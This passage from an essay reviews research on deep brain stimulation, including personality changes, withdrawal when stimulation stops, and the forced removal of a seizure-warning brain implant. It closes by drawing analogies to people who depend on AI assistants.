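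His wife is glad he suffers less, but she feels, "This is not the man I married." He talks to strangers in shops and does not notice when he annoys people. At dinner with friends he talks at length about brain stimulation research and asks them little about their lives. She is often embarrassed and goes out with him less. The couple tried other settings, but the compulsions came back at once.

The caregivers in Thomson and colleagues' study were also often ambivalent. Christopher's caregiver said he was more like the man he had been before the illness, "just a little bit more self-centred", which the caregiver attributed to his long illness. Another caregiver had forgotten what the real patient was like, but did not blame the stimulator.

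In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) tried to measure such differences with questionnaires. They tested 40 patients in Oslo before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives reported that the patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients' own ratings on that scale did not change significantly. Pham and colleagues suggested that patients may be less aware of changes in their own behaviour.

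This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers introduced the impulsiveness questionnaire partway through the study, and only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed it both times. The relatives' ratings rose by about three points and the patients' by about one, but the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly. Pham and colleagues also made 17 before-and-after comparisons of personality scores without correcting for their number. The strictest common correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.003, and none of their three positive results would pass it. The study is consistent with relatives noticing something that patients miss, but it does not show that they do.

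An interview study by Lewis and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues review, points to the same conclusion. Six of 27 Parkinson's patients thought they had changed, while ten of their caregivers, or about 44%, thought the patients had. The interviewers first asked a yes-or-no question about personality change and apparently asked for details only if the answer was yes. A patient who felt more like himself might well have said no.

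### The dispute over the evidence

Published estimates differ widely. Besides the six of 27 patients in Lewis's study and the eight of 17 in Gilbert's, an influential French study found that 19 of 29 Parkinson's patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. The researchers asked different questions, so averaging the results would make little sense.

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argued that ethicists had concluded far too much from such findings. They searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that stimulation changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self, and concluded that an unchallenged narrative had grown from a small number of studies. The literature still contains far more commentary than original data. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives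 on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, reviewed 77 works on the ethics of these treatments. They classed 65 as reviews, commentaries or opinion; ten were interview studies, and two reported original quantitative data. *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes*, a commentary that sides with Gilbert, warns that this literature can create unjustified fear of the treatment.

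A second complaint is that something other than stimulation may cause the changes. Parkinson's disease can itself change personality, and doctors usually alter a patient's drugs after the operation. About 17% of patients who take dopamine agonists, a common class of Parkinson's drug, develop compulsive behaviour such as gambling. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 17 patients with stimulators, 15 with a drug pump and a close relative of each recalled the patient's personality before treatment. Both groups of patients reported shifts, which suggests that some of the change is not specific to stimulation. Pham and colleagues partly answer the point about drugs. Their patients were taking about half as much dopamine medication after surgery as before, so if the drugs had caused the impulsiveness, it should have fallen.

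Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the trials Gilbert and his co-authors want may be unable to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. Comparing a patient with the current on and off, for instance, would miss a change that had built up over months and outlasted the stimulation.

In a different reply, the ethicists Zuk and Lázaro-Muñoz argued that theorists can clarify what a concept like autonomy covers and so help researchers develop the measures that Gilbert and his co-authors call for. The Amsterdam interviews support this argument, since patients with the same experience would have given opposite answers to the simple question "Have you changed?"

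Gilbert and his co-authors seem right about frequency. Nobody knows how often stimulation changes a patient's sense of self, and doctors should not present it as a likely result. But a patient deciding about surgery can reasonably want to know that some people have had this experience, even if nobody is certain of the cause.

### Three accounts of what is at stake for Adrian

When Adrian calls himself Adrian-2, he does not mean that Adrian-1 has died. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, separates two senses of identity that this way of talking can confuse. Numerical identity is about whether someone is still the same individual. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's account, it requires overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. A chain breaks only if fewer than half the usual number of connections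 survive from one day to the next, which stimulation hardly ever causes. Narrative identity is about which traits, values and experiences make someone the person he is.

According to the philosopher Marya Schechtman, people answer that question through the stories they use to understand their lives. The person must be able to explain how the parts of his life connect, and the story must fit the basic facts. Adrian's story meets both conditions. A disorder took over his life at 13, an operation he chose removed most of it, and his father's habits then emerged in him. But his wife's story, in which a side effect of the stimulation has made him tactless, fits the facts equally well. De Haan and colleagues object that the narrative account gives no grounds for choosing between the two. They also fear that it encourages patients to adjust their story when a doctor should be adjusting the device.

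Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, accepts the narrative view but thinks the danger is that parts of a person's story can lose their personal meaning even while the story remains coherent. If Adrian came to explain his friendliness to strangers purely by the voltage, his friendliness would make sense to him but would no longer express anything about him. Someone who is irritable because he is hungry may be relieved to have a physical explanation. He would find it harder to accept one for something he valued in himself, and he might begin to wonder whether his affection for his wife was also just chemistry.

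On a second account, a change is authentic if the person endorses it. This derives from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that people make a desire their own by wanting, on reflection, to have it. Pugh discusses an elderly patient who became aggressively hypersexual under stimulation, and the account fits his case well. Once his urges had subsided, he said that he did not want them and could not control them. They were not his in Frankfurt's sense, and they reduced his autonomy. Adrian, by contrast, endorses nearly everything about his new self, so on this account his change is authentic. But the stimulation may have influenced his endorsement as well as his behaviour, and the account provides no way to find out whether it did.

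The third account starts from what a person can do with and through other people. Baylis argues in *I Am Who I Am* (2011) that identity is always changing and that others help shape it, so stimulation threatens it only if the patient can no longer contribute meaningfully to the authorship of his own life. Goddard, in *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the "Lens of Agency"*, also puts agency first and treats identity as emerging from its exercise. Goering, Brown and Klein apply relational agency to neural devices and suggest that a device, like another person, can support or hinder someone's agency.

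Adrian has gained a lot by this standard. He goes to parties, and compulsions no longer control how he spends his day. He may also have lost some of his ability to notice how others respond to him, which he needs to keep the relationships he now enjoys. This account makes the best sense of the couple's disagreement because it treats his wife's complaint as evidence about a particular ability. She can be right that he misses signs of annoyance without knowing who the real Adrian is.

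However, Pugh sees a risk in giving relatives too much authority. Research suggests that people tend to think of someone's true self as good by their own standards. A wife who dislikes one of her husband's traits is therefore likely to think it isn't really part of him. If her view helped determine which values were really his, his autonomy would depend on whether she approved of what he valued.

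Pugh asks how a change affects wellbeing and autonomy, both established concerns in medical ethics, without deciding which theory of the self is right. On this approach, the change in Adrian is not in itself a reason for concern, since successful treatment for OCD is almost certain to change a person. His wellbeing has improved enormously, though his marriage and his wife have suffered somewhat. On autonomy, Pugh distinguishes a change in behaviour from a change in the values by which someone judges that behaviour. The hypersexual patient could still have decided competently whether the treatment was worth its side effects. A patient whose values had shifted would be deciding on different grounds, which Pugh considers arguably more serious. The Amsterdam interviews suggest that such shifts are uncommon in OCD, though they relied on people's reports of their own values.

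### Endorsing a change because of the change

If stimulation can affect what a patient approves of, his approval is not independent evidence that the change is good for him. Mania, as in the Dutch case, is the extreme example. De Haan and colleagues also describe a milder version, which they compare to drunkenness because people who are drunk rarely see it as a problem. Several of their participants had become more carefree in general and did not worry about how they had changed, though their partners sometimes did.

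The argument must have a limit, because it applies to every successful psychiatric treatment. One of Thomson and colleagues' patients felt like an angel compared with the devil she had been when depressed, and wanted to keep her new personality. She was judging her recovery in the better mood it had brought. It would be absurd to discount her opinion for that reason and trust the one she would have held while severely depressed. Her present satisfaction counts for something, but it would count for more if a source unaffected by the treatment supported it.

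Several sources could provide that support. Nine of the Amsterdam patients compared themselves with how they had been before the disorder, and some asked relatives who had known them as children. One man's older sister recognised the cheerful and mischievous boy she remembered. It also helps if patients can name something they have lost, as Janet could, because this suggests that they have not become pleased with everything. Adrian and his wife tried other settings, and the compulsions returned each time. This gives him a good reason to keep the present setting, whether or not it expresses his true self.

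A relative's disapproval is no more decisive. Partners often met the patient after the illness began, and they may have got used to someone quieter or more dependent. Janet's friends drifted away partly because she had started to stand up for herself, and by their standard her recovery was a change for the worse. Shaw and colleagues report that families often mourn familiar traits while the patient feels liberated. Adrian's wife has lost something real, and her unhappiness matters for her own sake, but it does not show that he has become less himself or that his doctors should treat her wishes as his.

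De Haan and colleagues leave it to the therapist to weigh these views and judge how reliable each one is. This is sensible in a clinic, where somebody is responsible for the settings and sees the patient regularly. It is less clear who would do this for someone using a commercial product at home.

### What could apply to AI

None of these studies involved AI, so they can only suggest what to look for in its users. The frequencies do not apply to AI users, and neither do the most alarming symptoms, such as mania and sudden hypersexuality, to the extent that the electrical current causes them. Much of the restoration that patients report depends on illness, because a patient can get her old self back only if a disease has taken it away. Patients have also been through brain surgery, often after every other treatment had failed, and may have a strong need to believe it was worthwhile.

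The problem of endorsement also arises with AI assistants. If the assistant has changed what the office manager thinks is important, she will use her new priorities to judge whether the change was for the better. This is no reason to distrust every opinion she has formed with it, but her satisfaction with the assistant cannot by itself show that its influence has been harmless. Users could also plausibly develop the distorted sense of ability that Gilbert and colleagues describe. A person who writes excellent letters with help may overestimate how well she writes on her own, much as the woman with the pool table overestimated her strength.

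Conversation with an assistant changes a person gradually and with her participation, whereas adjusting a stimulator can change her suddenly. Leuenberger argues that people are more likely to see a change as merely physical when it is sudden, when its cause is obvious and when they had little part in it. Someone who uses an assistant can say that she thought the matter over and changed her mind, which gives the change a meaning that a new voltage would not. But she may also fail to notice an influence that she would have rejected. During an adjustment of her stimulator, one of Gilbert and colleagues' patients set off to walk to her husband, who was several days away on foot. She knew that she was not herself and that the cause was the current, which her doctors had turned up that day. She contrasted this with her drugs, which "creep up on you", and an assistant's influence is more like theirs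 because it is also gradual.

The office manager might now say she is happy she didn't move to her sister's city, and that she feels more like herself for having stood firm. Her sister might say the assistant talked her out of it. Neither opinion settles the matter, because the happiness may come from the same conversations as the decision, and the sister wanted her to move. But the office manager can look up what she wrote to her sister before she consulted the assistant, go through the reasons again with a friend, and see whether they still persuade her. A check like this was very hard for Adrian, who fell ill at 13 and had no healthy adult self to compare with.

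## What happens when stimulation stops

The Dutch patient could reconsider his choice, and Adrian could try other settings, because a doctor can turn a stimulator down or off. Surgeons call DBS reversible and have long advertised this as an advantage over operations that destroy a small piece of brain tissue. In *Battery obsolescence, industry profit and deep brain stimulation*, the neurosurgeon Hariz (2019) objects that after some time patients can no longer just stop.

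Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, makes the narrower claim that many effects of stimulation are reversible in the short term, in the sense that someone can control when they end. This is a stronger sense of "reversible" than merely not being permanent. A cold, for example, goes away, but nobody can decide when. Because of this control, a patient can find out what it is like to live with the effects and then decide whether to continue. Pugh accepts that DBS as a whole is not fully reversible.

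Being able to turn off the current does not determine what condition the patient will be in afterward. The cases suggest four outcomes. The patient may lose a benefit and return roughly to his original condition. He may rebound, becoming worse than he was before treatment. A change that began under stimulation may last without it. The device may also leave permanent traces in his brain, such as scars. These outcomes can occur together. In Parkinson's disease, it is also hard to tell a lost benefit from a rebound because the illness keeps advancing during treatment. A man who stops after ten years would probably be worse than before his operation even if the current had left his brain unchanged.

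### When a battery runs out

Many deep brain stimulation (DBS) generators run on batteries that surgeons have to replace after a few years. If a battery runs out before then, a patient with Parkinson's disease becomes stiff and slow again. Occasionally this turns into an emergency called DBS withdrawal syndrome. Within hours or days the patient can barely move or swallow, becomes confused and develops a fever, and their muscles begin to break down. The drugs that used to help no longer work well enough.

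Most early reports described one or a few patients who had fallen dangerously ill, so they could not show how often this happens. Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, reviewed the records of 210 patients at Turkish hospitals and found 28 battery shutdowns. Most of the affected patients stayed stable or had only a temporary worsening of movement, but three needed intensive care.

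Three patients are 1.4% of all 210 and 10.7% of the 28 whose batteries failed. The lower figure describes the risk for anyone who had a stimulator during the years the study covered. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone whose stimulator has just stopped, but it is very uncertain because, with only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 28%.

The study has other limits. It was retrospective, and the researchers do not report how long the other 25 patients went without stimulation, so a patient who got a new battery the next day may count as having tolerated the loss. One of the three severe cases was a man whose generator had become infected, although the study counts him among the battery shutdowns. The researchers compared the 28 patients mainly with the 182 whose batteries had kept working. The two groups had similar ages, disease durations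 and drug doses, but this comparison cannot show why a few patients became critically ill after a shutdown and most did not.

A German guideline, *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* by Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger (2024), cites a centre where 15 of 434 patients lost stimulation for two to three months because parts of the device were infected. Twelve managed at home, though they had severe problems with movement. The other three needed intensive care, and two of them died. Those three patients make up a fifth of the interruptions, but the numbers are again tiny.

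The main treatment is to restart the current. After an infection, surgeons normally wait six weeks to three months before implanting a new generator. In five patients with withdrawal syndrome, they implanted it after an average of 23 days, giving antibiotics and placing it on the other side of the chest. Patients in this group had continued to deteriorate before the surgery, even on very high doses of medication. Afterward, all five survived, regained their independence and had no new infection. Their recovery is good evidence that the crisis was due at least partly to the missing current, not to advancing disease alone.

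### Whether the brain comes to depend on the current

Some neurologists think that the brain adapts to years of stimulation. On this hypothesis, the circuits that control movement reorganise and come to depend on the current, while the pathways that Parkinson's drugs act on become less sensitive. If the current then stops suddenly, the circuits cannot work and the drugs cannot compensate.

The main support comes from Grimaldi, Eusebio and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Brain Stimulation–Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease*. They compared 20 patients who had developed the syndrome with 15 who had lost stimulation without developing it. Patients with the syndrome had typically lived longer with both the disease and the stimulator. But because each extra year with a stimulator is also an extra year with Parkinson's, advanced illness alone might explain the result. Also, 27 of the 35 cases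 came from published reports, and doctors are more likely to write up a patient who nearly died than one who was fine.

The Turkish cases do not fit the pattern well. Pötter-Nerger and colleagues list more than five years of stimulation and more than 15 years of disease as risk factors. The three patients in intensive care had received stimulation for seven, two and four years, and none had been ill for more than 13 years. The man with two years of stimulation was 31 and had a genetic form of the disease, and his infection alone could have made him worse. Ömercikoğlu Özden and colleagues consider their results consistent with the hypothesis, because perhaps only a few patients become extremely dependent. The results are consistent with it, but a much higher rate would have been too.

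In *Electrophysiological Signature and the Prediction of Deep Brain Stimulation Withdrawal*, Trenado, Cif and colleagues (2021) tried to study dependence by simulating 100 oscillators, each with its own rhythm, that influence one another's timing. A regular pulse represented the stimulator. The researchers assumed that too much synchrony corresponds to symptoms, and varied how strongly the connections between oscillators tended to strengthen or weaken. When strengthening dominated, the network stayed synchronised whether the pulse was on or off, but when strengthening was weak, synchrony changed each time the pulse stopped or restarted. Patients might therefore react differently to withdrawal depending on how adaptable their brains are. However, the connections in the published equations do not change with the length of stimulation, so the model cannot show a network becoming dependent over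 the years.

In dystonia, even if years of deep brain stimulation reorganise the brain, some patients may end up needing the stimulator less. According to the review *Evidence of Neuroplastic Changes after Transcranial Magnetic, Electric, and Deep Brain Stimulation*, symptoms may return quickly if stimulation stops in the first years, but after longer treatment some patients keep their improvement. Wolf, Blahak and colleagues (2021), in *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia*, describe a 25-year-old man who remained improved after his battery ran out following six and a half years of stimulation. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* reports five patients who stopped stimulation five to eight years after surgery and kept the benefit over follow-ups of seven to 43 months.

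### Two patients with dead batteries

Two men with OCD also had very different experiences. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* (O'Rawe, Fang and colleagues, 2013) describes the first, a US veteran it calls MA. At his worst, he had tapped on his keyboard almost continuously for five days to keep his family from harm. Over two years of stimulation, his score on the Yale-Brown scale, which measures OCD severity from 0 to 40, fell from about 38 to about 25. He began volunteering at his church and got married.

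MA switched the stimulator off to save power when his first battery was running low. He relapsed completely within 24 hours and recovered after switching it on again. Surgeons later gave him a rechargeable battery, but he forgot the charger on a four-day trip. After the battery ran out, all his symptoms returned over about 24 hours, including severe depression and suicidal thoughts. His symptoms have also returned at other times when the battery was empty for a few hours. The repeated relapses are unlikely to be a coincidence, but MA could have known each time that the current was off, and his alarm may have added to the symptoms.

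The second man was a French boilermaker who developed OCD after his jacket caught fire at work. Maatoug, Valero-Cabré and colleagues (2020) report in *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* that three months after surgeons implanted the electrodes, before anyone had turned on the current, he still scored 22. After three months on his final settings, he scored 3. At a routine check, his psychiatrist found the battery flat, and nobody could work out how long it had been dead. The man and his doctors decided against another operation. A year later he scored 7 and still had no symptoms that troubled him.

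Maatoug and colleagues consider four explanations for the patient's improvement: a placebo effect, damage from inserting the electrodes, a late spontaneous recovery, and a short period of stimulation combined with the drugs he was still taking. Damage alone is unlikely, because he had been just as ill after three months with the electrodes in place. A placebo effect could explain why he improved while he believed the stimulator was working, but it less obviously explains the following year, when he knew it was not. His illness may also have been more likely to go away by itself, because it began in middle age, whereas OCD patients in DBS studies typically fell ill at around 15. His improvement lasted, but it is unclear whether the stimulation caused it.

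### A week without stimulation

Battery failures happen at random times, and often nobody measures the patient's symptoms just before and after. De Koning, Figee and colleagues (2016) planned the interruption in *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*. They recruited 16 OCD patients in Amsterdam who had been receiving stimulation for more than a year, and one dropped out. A psychiatrist rated the patients' symptoms with the stimulator on and again after a week with it off. The researchers then restarted it and asked the patients to rate their own symptoms from 0 to 10 over the next six hours, because the psychiatrist's scales are unsuitable for such rapid changes.

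| Symptom | Psychiatrist's score, stimulator on | After a week off | Fall in self-rating 30 minutes after restart | Fall after six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessions | 19.7 (with compulsions) | 28.6 (with compulsions) | 51% | 59% |
| Compulsions | as above | as above | 55% | 54% |
| Anxiety | 16.3 | 30.2 | 44% | 64% |
| Depression | 13.8 | 26.0 | 48% | 69% |

Before surgery, the patients had scored 33.1 on average for obsessions and compulsions. They therefore lost about two-thirds of their improvement in a week without stimulation. Much of the relief then came back within half an hour.

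Mood followed a different course, according to an earlier study from the same hospital, *Rebound of affective symptoms following acute cessation of deep brain stimulation* (2014). Ooms, Blankers and colleagues also switched off stimulation in 16 patients for a week, and found that anxiety and depression rose to about 40% above their level before surgery. This is the best evidence of a rebound. The two studies have the same design and similar results, but they probably share many patients, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

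De Koning's patients knew when the stimulator was on, and may have felt better partly because they expected to. Even among the five who had gained little from their first year of treatment, three reported improvements of more than 50% within two hours. In a separate study, *Cognitive-behavioural therapy augments the effects of deep brain stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the researchers stopped the current without patients or assessors knowing. OCD symptoms returned to their starting level, while anxiety and depression again became worse than at the start. Expectation is unlikely to explain the whole rebound, though a patient whose mood suddenly collapsed might have guessed that the current was off.

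Rebound can make it hard for patients to give up a stimulator even when it does not treat the illness they received it for. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, based on interviews with 18 patients, describes some whose compulsions never improved but who felt worse than before treatment when the device was off. The effect did not seem to fade with time. One of de Koning's participants switched his stimulator off every evening and on again every morning because the resulting lift in his mood eased his compulsions during the day.

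Stopping can also slow a patient's thinking slightly. In *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control*, Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues (2019) had 14 patients, most of them with depression, pick out the odd number while ignoring a distressing picture. The patients answered 34 milliseconds faster with the stimulator on than after an hour or more with it off. They knew whether it was on and always did the "on" test first, though practice should have made them faster in the second test. A patient would hardly notice so small a loss, unlike MA's obvious relapse.

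### What the electrodes leave behind

The scars around the electrodes remain whatever happens to the symptoms. Post-mortem studies cited in *Deep brain stimulation as neuroimmune-metabolic modulation in Parkinson's disease and beyond* found an average thickness of roughly 100 to 160 micrometres, a little more than a sheet of paper. Another review, *Insertional effect following electrode implantation*, notes that neuron loss did not seem prominent in human samples. *White Matter Changes Along the Electrode Lead* examined MRI scans of 30 patients and found probable scarring along the electrodes in 26. The affected volume was larger in patients whose surgeons had used more test electrodes, which suggests that the operation itself caused part of the damage.

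Pugh argues that scars like these matter less than an irreversible effect that harms the patient's wellbeing, just as a scar on the skin matters less than an amputation. This seems right, as long as the scars stay harmless. He also cites two patients who were left with epilepsy, a much more serious effect, after DBS for chronic pain. A permanent effect can also be good for the patient, as it was for the dystonia patients who stayed well without stimulation.

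### Abrupt and planned stopping

MA and the Amsterdam patients all lost stimulation suddenly and completely, but only the Amsterdam patients had planned for it. They had agreed to a week off, a psychiatrist assessed them, and the researchers could restart the stimulator at any time. MA was away from home, suicidal and without his charger. The Amsterdam patients still had a rebound, but planning limited how long it lasted.

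Advance warning is not enough if nobody can restart the device. Surgeons know exactly when stimulation will end when they remove an infected generator, yet three of the 15 German patients who had this done became critically ill. Pötter-Nerger and colleagues therefore recommend checking the battery every three to six months in Parkinson's patients, and replacing it well before it runs out in those most at risk.

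A planned stop can also include a test. Before four of the five dystonia patients stopped, their doctors first pretended to switch the stimulator off, to see whether merely believing it was off would bring symptoms back. These patients did well, but their doctors had chosen them because they had been consistently better for a long time. Patients picked at random would be unlikely to do as well.

Doctors often stop drugs in stages. Between 15% and 24% of Parkinson's patients who reduce or stop dopamine agonists have withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety, pain and cravings. Pötter-Nerger and colleagues suggest lowering the dose slowly, for example by 2 milligrams of ropinirole a day. Nobody has proved that a slower reduction prevents withdrawal, but it lets doctors notice problems early and reintroduce the drug if necessary. In one group of patients with withdrawal symptoms, 15% could not give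 up the drugs. A clinician could also lower a stimulator's current in steps, but none of these DBS studies compared that with switching it off at once.

The difference between abrupt and planned stopping also applies to AI, although an outage will not give users a fever and there is no reason to expect the rebound seen in Amsterdam, which followed the loss of an electrical current. If the office manager's assistant fails on the morning of a council meeting, she loses her drafts and notes along with its help. If she plans a week without it in a quiet month, she can save her files, warn her employer, and turn it back on if a tenant's case goes wrong. She would also learn more about her own abilities from the planned week, because in an outage she could not tell whether she was struggling for lack of skill or for lack of her files. But she can restart the assistant only if the provider still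 offers it, just as a patient can restart a stimulator only if nobody has removed it.

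## The seizure-warning implant that a patient did not want removed

In 2013, surgeons in Melbourne removed a brain implant from Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy. The implant still worked and she wanted to keep it, but its maker, NeuroVista, had run out of money. Ethicists call this non-voluntary explantation. Of the clinical cases, hers comes closest to losing an AI adviser, because the implant warned her when a seizure was likely, without stimulating her brain, and she decided what to do about it.

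### How the device worked

NeuroVista, a Seattle company, ran the device's first human trial on 15 Australians whose epilepsy did not respond well to drugs. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a New Yorker article for which a journalist visited Leggett in 2020, describes her operation. A surgeon drilled a small hole in her skull and laid a silicone strip with sixteen electrodes across the surface of her brain. Wires ran under the skin to a unit in her chest, which sent the recordings wirelessly to a hand-held unit about the size of two stacked flip phones. She was supposed to keep the hand-held unit with her at all times.

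At first the device only recorded. The operation had disturbed the patients' brain activity so much that the researchers almost abandoned the trial, but the signals settled after a couple of months. Once the implant had recorded about six of Leggett's seizures, the researchers tuned an algorithm to her brain. From then on, the hand-held unit lit up red and beeped when the algorithm predicted a seizure. The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser's. She had about fifteen minutes, enough to get home and into bed. She later took medication at each warning, early enough for it to work, and stopped having seizures.

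Leggett's implant was a brain-computer interface that only recorded her brain activity and warned her of seizures, but some papers describe it incorrectly. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of 100 publications, write that it also stimulated the brain. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, refer to its "electrical currents". Leggett could doubt or ignore a warning, as the office manager can with her assistant's advice. The coupling went both ways, since researchers fitted the algorithm to her brain while she planned her days around its predictions.

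The implant warned only about seizures, whereas an AI assistant can comment on almost anything, including what its user ought to want. But both can be hard to check for someone who always follows their advice. If Leggett took a pill at every red light and no seizure came, she could not tell whether the alarm was false or the pill had prevented a seizure.

### Six patients with the same device

*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen participants, five in person and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 felt able to "push on" and do what he wanted, such as playing cricket, but did not think the device had changed him as a person.

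Patient 6 had suffered depression, anguish and a lot of teasing because of her epilepsy. The implant was "like an alien at first", but she got used to it and compared it to a teddy bear that was there every night. In the end, she said, "it was me, it became me". She slept better, could bake and bathe safely, and made decisions without worrying about the next seizure. She also felt that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues interpret as a distorted view of her capacities. That may be too harsh, because someone who no longer has unexpected seizures really can do more. The researchers acknowledge that interviews alone cannot show how accurate such feelings are.

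Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She had had seizures since she was 16 and coped by pretending they didn't exist. Before the operation she felt strange only during a seizure, but with the implant she felt sick all the time, because the unit was "always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control over what she was going to do and became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

Hannah Galvin, a participant who gave the New Yorker a very similar account, also hated her device's warning light, which flashed constantly. The device was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She complained but felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously, and she was very relieved when the device came out.

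Accurate information can therefore harm the person who receives it. Leggett could respond to an occasional warning by taking a pill, but Galvin could probably have done little with a hundred a day. This difference may matter as much as how each woman felt about having epilepsy. Gilbert and colleagues emphasise the patient's attitude, and suggest that researchers may turn away people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. One distressed patient is weak evidence for excluding a whole group. Researchers could instead use the initial recording period to estimate how often the light will come on, and ask the patient whether she still wants to see it.

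Patient 4's device only gave warnings, and the patient took little notice of it: "I just kept on doing my own thing." A patient cannot ignore the current from a brain stimulator in this way. Patient 3 also received only warnings, but she could not put them out of her mind.

Six volunteers are too few to show how common each reaction is. Gilbert and colleagues did not interview relatives, though they note that a family may see changes that the patient does not. But the interviews show that people can respond in opposite ways to the same device, so a policy that suits Patient 6 may be wrong for Patient 3.

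### How Rita Leggett lost her implant

As an adult, Leggett had a seizure roughly every week. One fall broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. Ten patients completed the trial, and according to the New Yorker, the device worked very well for three of them, including Leggett. While she had the implant, she tried online dating for the first time and married a man she met that way. On her wedding day she left the hand-held unit off because it didn't go with her dress, and she had a feeling she would be all right.

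NeuroVista had spent 70 million dollars on the technology and the trial and could not find enough new investors. When Leggett learned that the implant would have to come out, her husband asked her neurologist whether he could prevent this. According to Vooijs and colleagues, the couple considered taking out a second mortgage to keep the implant. The team let her keep it for as long as possible, and she eventually consented to the operation. She described switching the device off as "the beginning of a mourning period". She received no counselling after the trial.

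Leggett was Patient 14 in the trial. She is very probably also Patient 6 in the interviews, although Gilbert and his co-authors do not name their participants. She was the sixth and last participant Gilbert reached, and an extract from MIT Technology Review on the website jmason.ie (2024) attributes to her a remark Patient 6 made about being "more capable of making good decisions". Cassinadri identifies her as "patient R", the subject of a later case study.

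For *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed the patient over six years. They report that she gained new abilities to plan and act while she had the implant, and that losing them caused traumatic harm that lasted for years. They believe hers is the first reported case of its kind and potential evidence that removing the implant infringed her rights.

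The study is good evidence that Leggett suffered, but it does not show how much of her suffering came from losing the device rather than from the return of her epilepsy or the way the trial ended. It relies on one woman's own account, and Ienca had earlier helped propose some of the rights at issue. Vooijs and colleagues found no study that had systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after a device was taken out, so nobody can say how often removal causes this kind of harm.

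When the journalist met Leggett six years after the removal, she wept and said, "I miss my device." But she was also free of seizures. Before the implant, the confusion that followed each seizure had made it hard for her to notice the signs of the next one. Now, when she gets a "flip-floppy" feeling, she takes medication, sometimes after asking her husband, who tells her to trust her first instinct. She said that losing the implant was terrible, but that she had gained something valuable from it and would love to have another.

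Cassinadri describes the harm to her abilities as irreversible. That seems too strong, since she found another way to prevent her seizures. Her grief lasted longer than the seizures, which suggests she missed more than the warnings. She told the journalist that she and the device had been "calibrated together", and she had never before had a self she could trust.

### Whether the removal violated her rights

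In 2017 Ienca and Andorno proposed a set of rights to protect people's minds from new technology. The two that matter most here are the right to mental integrity, which protects against harmful interference with a person's mind without her consent, and the right to psychological continuity, which protects her identity and the continuity of her mental life from changes that others impose.

In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) ask whether Leggett's case violated these rights, and whether the answer depends on where her mind ends. They conclude, as summarised in their *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, that the removal violated both rights on either of two views of the mind, which they consider equally open to use. On an internalist view, her mind was in her brain and the device supported it from outside, so she lost a crucial support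 for her abilities and suffered distress. On an extended view, the device had become part of her mind, so she lost part of herself. They also find that the removal violated her cognitive liberty, or control over her own mind, because refusing the operation would have exposed her to harm.

The philosophical dispute makes a difference because the internalist argument, as they summarise it, proves too much. A psychotherapist who retires may also take away a crucial support and cause real distress, but hardly anyone would say she has violated her patient's mental integrity. To show that NeuroVista wronged Leggett, we would also need a reason why the company owed her continued support.

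In his 2025 article, Cassinadri defines the right more exactly. Someone violates it if they exert a significant influence on a person's mind that bypasses her reasoning, if she has not given informed consent, and if she suffers mental harm as a result. The harm can be to function, meaning that she can no longer do something, or to experience, meaning that she suffers. It can also occur within her own body and brain, or in the larger system that she forms with a device. He applies these distinctions to Leggett:

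| | Within her body and brain | In the system of person and device |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to function | Her seizures returned | She lost abilities to plan, decide and regulate herself that depended on the device |
| Harm to experience | She felt pain and distress, and her sense of who she was broke down | None, unless consciousness itself can extend into a device |

The table describes what she lost better than the word "harm" would. It is less clear that the case meets the other two conditions. If the device was outside her mind, removing it deprived her of information, and it is odd to call that an influence bypassing her reasoning. Cancelling a newspaper delivery does not bypass the reader's reasoning. If the device was part of her mind, the surgeon altered her mind directly. The case therefore seems to count as a violation under this definition only on the extended view, even though Cassinadri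 and Ienca wanted to find a violation without it.

Cassinadri holds that consent requires a patient to have known about the mental effects in advance. She partly waives her right if she knowingly accepts a change of personality in exchange for pain relief, but not if nobody warned her. Leggett eventually consented, but nobody could have told her beforehand what losing the device would be like, because nobody had ever had one.

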